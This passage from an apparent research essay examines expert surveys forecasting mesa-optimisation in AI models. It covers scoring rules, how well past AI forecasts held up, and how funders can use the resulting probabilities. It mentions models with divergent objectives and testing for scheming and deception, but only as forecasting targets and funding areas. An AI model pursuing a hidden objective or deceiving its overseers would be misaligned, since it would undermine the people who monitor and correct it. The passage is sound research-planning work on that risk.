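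The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how much experts in general would converge. But the much larger 2022 tournament had a similar outcome. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months, with rewards for persuasive ones, and neither group changed the other's views much. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents change their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24% that nobody's had, while 41% said it was complicated. Many in that last group thought the work had clarified when each theory held. Organisers of a mesa-optimisation survey should likewise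 expect discussion to clarify what experts disagree about but leave most of the disagreements unresolved.

### One number or the full spread

The main reason to publish a single pooled number is that some decisions require one. A funder comparing the expected benefits of two projects has to multiply by some probability, and a pooled forecast will usually be more accurate than that of any expert the funder happens to know. A single number is also harder to misuse. If the published range is 2% to 95%, advocates on each side can quote the end they prefer and truthfully say that an expert believes it. If the survey runs every year with the same method and a similar panel, a single number also makes it easy to see whether opinion is changing.

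But pooling the answers into a single number hides what the sorting procedure is meant to find. The number can fall between two clusters of belief, like those among Field's respondents, and it depends on who replies, as Bensinger's averages did. A pooled 45% might mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the experts are nearly certain that models will plan and the other half nearly certain they won't. In the first case, more basic research may help everyone. In the second, a funder should look for an experiment whose result the two halves predict differently, and the survey's conditional forecasts can help identify one.

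A single number is enough when the question has one clear meaning, the groups give similar answers and the decision depends only on the average probability. The full spread is more useful to readers who are deciding what to investigate or want to know how much the result depends on the choice of experts. Both kinds of reader will use a survey on mesa-optimisation, so organisers should publish the single number and the spread, but they should never publish a figure that combines the three senses of the term.

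For each of the three questions, the report should show every answer as an anonymous dot, arranged by group, with each group's median. The pooled number can follow, calculated with a formula and group weights that the organisers announced before they saw any results. They should print the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds together. If the three differ by more than about five percentage points, or by more than a factor of two when the probabilities are small, readers should rely on the individual answers instead of the pooled number.

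## How accurate such forecasts have been

Some forecasts from expert surveys about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. None was about mesa-optimisation, but they show how far wrong experts can be and in which direction.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score averages the squared penalty described earlier over n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is again 0, and more negative scores are worse.

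The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score therefore better separates experts who give the divergent-objective question very small probabilities, though a single 0% forecast for an event that happens would make an expert's overall score infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts were.

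A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill under either scoring rule. Suppose that certain events happen 20% of the time, and that one forecaster always answers 20% and another always answers 10%. The second forecaster is worse, but gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time. The better forecaster's average lead on the Brier score is only 0.01 per question. It would take about 250 independent questions to distinguish that lead clearly from chance.

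### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change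 slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
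| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave this combination of results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong four times, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

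Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that experts underestimate technological progress.

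Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions also doesn't help in choosing between experts who disagree about the long run, because it had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### One year ahead and ten years ahead

Forecasts of AI benchmarks only a year ahead have been better. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The forecasters were also nearly exact on a test of open-ended machine-learning research. They overestimated a programming benchmark by 7 percentage points, and underestimated one on computer use by 13 and one on cybersecurity by 20.

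The same people were less accurate about consequences outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. One question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks before the year ended. A question about mesa-optimisation that relied on a company's own definition could become unanswerable in the same way.

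In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. The translation forecast was about right, and AI reached the essay milestone about three years early. In the 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. Coding agents could do the first two by 2026.

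These milestones are only a rough test of accuracy because the surveys didn't specify who would judge them. For the song, for example, there was no rule about who would listen or how many listeners it would have to fool. The year by which researchers gave even odds of machines that could do every task also moved, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

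The most striking recent miss concerns LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by the end of 2027. The median rose to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely, but nine in ten gave less than 45% for 2027.

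A year later, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and the company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the model on all six remaining problems a week earlier. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said "We didn't expect it to solve any".

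On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code and reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day.

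Whether the 2027 forecast was wrong depends on the exact resolution criteria. Murphy and colleagues set the deadlines at 31 December of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and a question can resolve as "yes" only if there is a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute published a statement that could qualify, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*. The institute called the announcement of a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous and defended its unhurried way of evaluating solutions.

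On a stricter reading, a solution would count only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted it under its prize rules. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians, which the institute judges at its own discretion (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). Proofs that first appeared in autumn 2026 can't meet these conditions before autumn 2028, so on this reading the answer for 2027 is no.

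The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.30 if the answer is yes, or 0.01 and −0.11 if it is no. The table below gives average Brier scores over all three dates. It includes scores for Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, who explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

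| How the three dates resolve | Median expert (10%, 20%, 60%) | Mayland (2%, 40%, 80%) | Answering 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for all three | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| No for 2027, yes for 2030 and 2040 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| No for 2027 and 2030, yes for 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

If the question is read in its ordinary sense, AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and the experts did much worse than someone who always answered 50%. On the narrowest reading, they may still do well. The three dates also amount to only one test, since a single early solution can settle all of them. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this miss alone would be weak evidence of a general fault. It is stronger evidence because the tournament participants had erred in the same direction on AI.

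### Which arguments held up

LEAP's respondents also wrote down their reasons, so it is possible to check the arguments as well as the numbers.

Many people with low forecasts relied on base rates, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within t years is

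1 − e^(−t/25)

The base rate for people solving these problems gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's answers for the first two dates were almost the same as these, as if AI would change little before 2030. Mayland objected that the problems were about a century old on average, which would make the rate even lower. The base rate failed because it described how fast people solve these problems, and AI was now solving them. Base rates for training methods could mislead forecasters about mesa-optimisation for the same reason.

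Many respondents with low forecasts thought the two-year waiting period made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. They were probably right about 2027 if a yes requires formal acceptance, but they overstated the obstacle for 2030, because a solution published as late as 2028 could still qualify. The institute took more than seven years to award the only prize so far, so a yes by 2030 is still uncertain.

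Mayland used the rule more carefully, giving 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. On his reading, the second figure implied at least a 40% chance that someone would publish an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2028. Most answers don't show which step the expert doubted. An expert who gave 10% for 2027 may have thought the mathematics too hard, or may have expected a solution soon but doubted that the institute would act in time.

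This could also explain the answers to a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The question required the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, but did not involve the Clay institute. At one point, its 14 forecasters gave a 39% chance of this happening before 2030, nearly twice the LEAP median for the end of 2030.

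Evidence from people close to the work was valuable but contradictory. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Respondents with high forecasts often cited his statement, and it influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else did. His prediction was right about the problem and only slightly early, although a different company solved it first. Another expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Both men were well informed, and a forecaster could not have known from their positions which to believe.

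Respondents also disagreed about whether progress on easier mathematics was relevant. Those with high forecasts cited AI's Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. One mathematician replied that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That difference is real, but it didn't hold AI back for long. Others thought AI would need a new architecture or deep conceptual creativity. The architecture argument looks weak now that language models working with a proof checker have succeeded. It is harder to judge how creative the proofs are, because mathematicians are still working to understand them.

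Respondents had interpreted the phrase "substantially assist" in different ways, but this mattered less than expected. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes result was controversial. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI started only after hearing about closely related work by him and Alpöge. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI models too, so the dispute is about credit and hardly affects the forecast.

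### LEAP's revisions in 2026

LEAP's experts had already begun to revise their views before either proof appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale compares AI with earlier technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

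The panel also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

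Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to raise their estimate next year, they would raise it now. The upward revisions in both the AI Impacts and LEAP surveys therefore suggest that experts had been too slow to respond to evidence of rapid progress, although one unexpected acceleration could have caused most of these revisions.

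### What carries over to claims about model internals

This record only partly justifies moving experts' forecasts of mesa-optimisation earlier. If planning develops as models become more capable, experts who underestimate capabilities may expect planning to appear later than it will. But demonstrating mesa-optimisation also depends on interpretability research, for which there is no comparable record of forecasts. That research could progress faster than experts expect, as in AI, or slower, as in climate technology.

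Experts may underestimate the chance that a model will develop a capability and overestimate the chance that researchers will demonstrate it in time, and these errors can push a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that a large model will plan internally and, if it does, a 30% chance that researchers will demonstrate it in time. Ignoring false demonstrations, the probability of a demonstration in time is 12%. Tripling the odds that the model will plan raises 40% to 67%, and the overall forecast to 20%. But if the chance of a demonstration is really only 10%, the corrected forecast is 7%, lower than the original. An adjustment for past underestimates should therefore apply only to the capability part of the forecast.

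Forecasts about mathematics are also much easier to score, because software such as Lean can check a proof. In the Riemann case, outside organisations endorsed the result within a day, although mathematicians will need years to understand the proof, and the institute that set the problem also wants that understanding. No equivalent software exists for claims about planning, so they could take much longer to settle after a first announcement.

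In the tournament, extrapolating the current trend beat individual forecasters. Simple rules like this are also less useful for mesa-optimisation, because no one publishes a yearly measure of planning in large models. Researchers could start one by running the same rhyme-swapping experiment on each new generation of open models. The results would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate and let them score their predictions each year, though they would not settle whether a model compares alternatives.

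Hardly any forecasts about interpretability have resolved. The tournament's resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and other outward signs of progress. Yudkowsky's market on understanding language models runs until the end of 2026. Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that transformers contain no separate optimiser, but gave no probability or date that anyone could score. The DeepMind researcher's remark that interpretability had exceeded their expectations is only one person's recollection.

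One tournament question that is still open may be a closer comparison. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts 9%. Like a claim about planning, the question involves a disputed concept and depends on somebody's judgement. The answer will show how well forecasters can predict one person's verdict, which is easier than predicting what a large panel will conclude from experiments that no one has yet designed.

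## Using the probabilities to choose research

An expert estimate that mesa-optimisation has a 30% chance of appearing matters to a research funder only if a different estimate would have led to a different choice. The funder cannot decide what to fund from the estimate alone.

### When a probability changes a decision

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. One would build tools that detect internal optimisation. These would be worth 10 units if mesa-optimisation appears in time to matter, say by 2035, and 2 if it doesn't, because tools for examining models have other uses. The other project is behavioural testing, which looks at what models do and ignores their internals. It would be worth 6 either way. If p is the probability that mesa-optimisation appears in time, the detection tools are worth on average

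10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

This is more than 6 only if p is above 50%. At 30% the tools are worth 4.4, so the funder should choose testing.

The funder would make the same choice at 10% or 45%, so it can use expert probabilities about mesa-optimisation even though, as critics often object, they suggest a precision they don't have. A range of 15% to 45% is enough to settle the decision, but a range of 40% to 60% would leave it open.

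The same example shows what better information is worth. If the funder could find out for certain whether mesa-optimisation will appear, they would choose the tools 30% of the time and get 10, and choose testing the other 70% and get 6. That averages 7.2, or 1.2 more than choosing testing without the information. No survey can be worth more than 1.2 to this funder. A real survey would only shift the estimate:

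| What the funder might believe afterwards | Value added |
|---|---|
| 45% (chance of one quarter) or 25% (three quarters) | 0 |
| 60% (one quarter) or 20% (three quarters) | 0.2 |
| 100% (30% chance) or 0% (70% chance) | 1.2 |

In the second row, the funder switches to detection tools a quarter of the time and gets 6.8 instead of 6, which adds 0.2 on average. The survey in the first row also changes the funder's estimate, but it doesn't help because both results leave the estimate below the 50% needed to switch. A survey is worth running if it has a real chance of moving someone's estimate across the threshold at which they would change their plans. Organisers can check this in advance by asking funders what that threshold is.

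That gain has to be weighed against the money and time the survey would take. If one unit is worth $1 million, the survey in the second row is worth $200,000. Paying 200 respondents would cost about $33,000, and staff and seed experiments would add to that. The schedule proposed earlier would also take about 810 hours of respondents' time, or five months of full-time work for one person. Most of those hours would come from researchers who could otherwise be studying models. That is a lot for one funder's choice between two projects, but much easier to justify if several funders use the answers.

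The calculation also assumes that the survey's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that when experts like these say 60%, the event happens only 40% of the time. The tools are then worth 5.2, so a funder who switches to them loses 0.8. The survey leads to a switch a quarter of the time, so on average it lowers the value of the funder's choice by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2. Too few forecasts about interpretability have resolved to rule out an error of this size. A cautious funder might average the survey's 60% with their own 30%, but the resulting 45% is too low to justify switching, so they would fund testing whatever the survey found. Funders should therefore decide how much weight to give the experts before paying for the survey.

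The threshold is less sharp for a funder who can split the money. The first grants to a project usually do more good than the last, so the best share for detection tools rises gradually with p. Even small shifts in p therefore have some value, though a shift half as large is worth roughly a quarter as much.

### What else a ranking needs

The most probable form of mesa-optimisation is not necessarily the best one to work on. A funder also needs to know how much harm it would do, whether the work would succeed, how long it would take and what other people are already doing. Here are invented figures for three projects that cost the same:

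| | Study in-context learning | Monitor internal planning | Detect divergent objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this form appears by 2035 | 95% | 45% | 4% |
| Harm if it appears and nobody has prepared | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the work can prevent the harm | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that it is ready in time | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody else would do it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
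| Expected benefit (all five multiplied) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The ranking by expected benefit is the reverse of the ranking by probability. A survey about timing supplies only the first row of the table. Its results can still change the top choice, because halving the 4% would put planning first, but so would halving any other figure in that column.

False precision is a more serious problem here than in the choice between two projects, because errors multiply. If each of the five figures is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of almost five. The difference between 1.3 and 1.6 is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 0.1 and 1.3 is large enough that a funder could reasonably drop the first project.

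The last row also shows how herding can lead funders to duplicate work. If every funder reads the same survey and makes the same calculation, they may all pay for work on divergent objectives. Once one funder has paid for it, the chance that nobody else would do the work might fall from 80% to 20%. The expected benefit of funding it would then be 0.4 for the next funder, who would do better to fund planning. Funders who share a forecast therefore also need to tell each other what they have already funded.

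### Conditional questions

Conditional questions can fill in some of the other rows. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how their decisions would change the outcome. They recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different choices. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that decision-makers often find conditional forecasts about policies most helpful.

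A survey could ask for the probability that a tool will reliably detect internal planning by 2031 if funders spend an extra $20 million on interpretability by the end of 2028, and the probability if they don't. If the answers are 35% and 25%, respondents expect the extra money to raise the probability by ten percentage points. That difference already accounts for the chance of success, the time available and the work that others would do anyway.

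Experts asked how likely a tool is to succeed if funders spend an extra $20 million may treat the spending as evidence about the state of the research. Funders might spend the money because someone had made a breakthrough, in which case the tool would be more likely to succeed even if the money achieved nothing. Organisers can avoid this by asking respondents to imagine that a coin toss decides whether funders spend the money.

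METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions in a small pilot, published in August 2025, on whether AI would speed up AI research. Ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in machine-learning research or AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. This meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

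| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

When participants assumed that AI could do month-long projects, the gap between the groups fell from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters, and these figures do not show how far apart the groups would be if AI failed. Both groups would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. For the same reason, a test that everyone expects models to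 pass is not worth funding for the information it provides.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. The extreme effects included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but left them far apart. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. The superforecasters were divided about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

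Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, and METR says that some of the medians are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have interpreted the terms differently. Even so, the pilot suggests that experts surveyed on mesa-optimisation could agree about when large models will plan internally and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the harm. The survey should therefore also ask how likely serious damage would be if a model with a divergent objective were in wide use.

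### Forecasting what an experiment would change

Conditional forecasts can also show whether an experiment is worth running. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey attached to a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use language models, while others had only the internet. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted them and estimated the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028.

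The results surprised most of the forecasters. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Yet when 65 of the forecasters answered again, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimate. When respondents considered a hypothetical trial of newer models in which 25% succeeded with a model and 5% without one, the median estimate rose to 0.7%.

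An experiment can overturn people's expectations and still barely change the probability on which a decision depends. Before paying for a large study of planning in language models, a funder could ask a few experts how each possible result would change their forecasts. If no result would move those forecasts past the point where the funder's decision would change, the study needs some other justification.

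The study is also relevant to how far to defer to experts. The virologists knew most about the laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecast for novices using language models was 40%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but specialist knowledge did not guarantee accuracy.

The forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together the second time. By then, respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so it isn't clear whether they were responding to the evidence or copying each other. Organisers of a mesa-optimisation survey should show respondents the result of an experiment first, collect their new forecasts, and only then show them each other's forecasts.

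### Finding the most informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, published in 2024, tested a systematic way to find cruxes. In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view if it did or did not happen.

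The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The measure accounts for how much an event would make forecasters revise their forecasts and how likely the event is, so a shocking but extremely unlikely event scores low. This figure is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, but popular questions are plausibly often poor cruxes. People choose them because the events matter or are fun to predict, and rarely because the answers would change anyone's mind about something else.

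The institute calls its measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief rather than improvements in a decision. A question that would move the funder in the first example from 30% to either 45% or 25% could score well and still be useless to that funder. The measure is best used to make a shortlist, which each funder can then compare with their own thresholds.

Writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and the institute recommends drafting only one or two per interview in future. A survey on mesa-optimisation could collect questions during its card-sorting interviews with little extra work.

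None of the conditional questions will match how some experts think about the problem. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities, since it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. A sceptic about mesa-optimisation could assign probabilities to each step of a colleague's argument and see which step they reject.

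### Warning signs that start work

A funder who chooses behavioural testing can decide in advance what would change that choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help. They also suggest using forecasts mainly to identify scenarios worth preparing for. This reduces the risk of false precision, because a scenario can deserve a plan whether its probability is 10% or 30%.

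The strength of a sign depends on how much more likely it is if mesa-optimisation is coming than if it isn't. The funder at 30% has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, and needs odds of 1 to reach the 50% threshold, so a trigger must be at least 2.3 times as likely if mesa-optimisation is coming as if it isn't. Suppose experts say that an experiment would succeed 60% of the time if mesa-optimisation is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Success would then raise the funder's probability from 30% to 56%, enough to switch to detection tools. If the figures were 60% and 40%, success would raise it only to 39%, and the funder should carry on as before.

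For mesa-optimisation, a funder might agree to triggers like these:

| Sign | Work it would start |
|---|---|
| Swapping activations at the line break changes the rhyme in most large open models | Tests of whether models compare several possible endings |
| Two independent teams show a large model ranking alternatives before it writes | Detection tools that developers can use before releasing a model |
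| The same internal goal controls a model's choices in unrelated tasks | Tests of whether that goal conflicts with what training rewarded |

Waiting for a sign of mesa-optimisation works only if it leaves enough time to build the tools. The funder can shorten the time needed to build them by paying now for the slowest parts, such as training researchers and arranging access to models. Publishing the sign in advance also gives companies a reason to avoid the experiment that would reveal it, so outside researchers must be able to run that experiment.

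### A dated record of beliefs

Surveys have value even if nobody acts on them right away, because they stop people from misremembering what they expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Without the record, many experts might now remember expecting a score that high so soon. But a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five while earlier leading models had solved three between them.

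A forecasting record can also show whom to believe. Rosenberg admits being underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress, and thinks it would be much more useful to identify the people worth trusting. The institute is now trying to do so with LEAP's results. In a comment on the essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, someone who works on the yearly AI forecasting surveys similarly wrote that the surveys are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to find accurate forecasters, and explicitly not to produce forecasts for direct use in important decisions.

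The most realistic early use of a survey on mesa-optimisation may be to build a record of how well each expert forecasts. The experts in a first round would be untested, so funders should give their probabilities little weight. By the third or fourth round, the results of some of the experiments they forecast would be known, and funders could better judge whom to listen to. The record should include experts' reasons as well as their probabilities, so that readers can tell whether someone was right for the reason they gave.

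### Asking researchers what matters

Asking experts directly which research to fund would be simpler than working it out from their probabilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this for 105 areas of AI reliability and security in *Expert Survey* (2025). They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated the areas they knew.

Respondents said how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The first, which measured importance, was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the top area and the ones most relevant to mesa-optimisation:

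| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which capabilities emerge as models grow (ranked first) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing models for scheming, deception, persuasiveness and awareness of their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Understanding the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 |
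| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Eliciting knowledge that a model has but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |

The broad pattern is believable. Respondents preferred evaluation and monitoring to theory, and thought a deep understanding of models was important but hard to achieve with $10 million in two years. The exact ranking is not very reliable. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from first to sixth. A 5 on an agreement scale also doesn't mean 25% more benefit than a 4, so multiplying the ratings gives only a rough guide.

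Respondents chose which areas to rate and were likely to choose their own, which may be why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The two-year limit also counts against slow work. Research on the kinds of solution that training tends to favour ranked near the bottom, though it could help to show whether training produces mesa-optimisers.

The survey asked for conclusions, so each respondent had to combine the probability of harm, its size and the chance of success in their head. If two people disagree, nobody can tell which of these they disagree about. One experiment might settle a disagreement about probability, but it wouldn't settle one about what $10 million can buy. It is also impossible to score a rating of 4 against what happens. However, respondents can include considerations that a set of forecasts would miss, and the task is quicker.

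### How well researchers agree about proposals

Experts often disagree when they judge specific proposals. The TASTE study by Baig and colleagues, published in August 2026, mainly tested whether AI models can pick the better of two safety proposals, but it also measured how well people agree. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people rated each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

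When researchers compared two proposals that answered the same research question, one researcher's initial preference matched those of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was no better after discussion, at 49%. It reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and these judgements were fewer than a fifth of the total. The benchmark used only these confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the expert's choice on 77% of these pairs.

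The 77% therefore describes clear cases. When two decent proposals compete for one grant, the figures near 50% are probably a better guide. All these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. One reader of Baig and colleagues' announcement objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, and real reviewers with more time might agree more often. But a survey that asks busy people to rate many research areas also leaves them little time for each one.

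A funder could use experts' direct judgements to reject clearly weak proposals, and use conditional forecasts to choose among the rest. The funder can later check a forecast that a project will produce a working detection tool by 2029, for example, and over several rounds of grants can learn which reviewers forecast accurately.

A handful of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* objected to the project itself, because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on how their work might have an impact. The objection is reasonable when nobody has a decision to make, but a few hours of expert time is a small expense for a funder about to commit millions.

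### Surveys that have changed a decision

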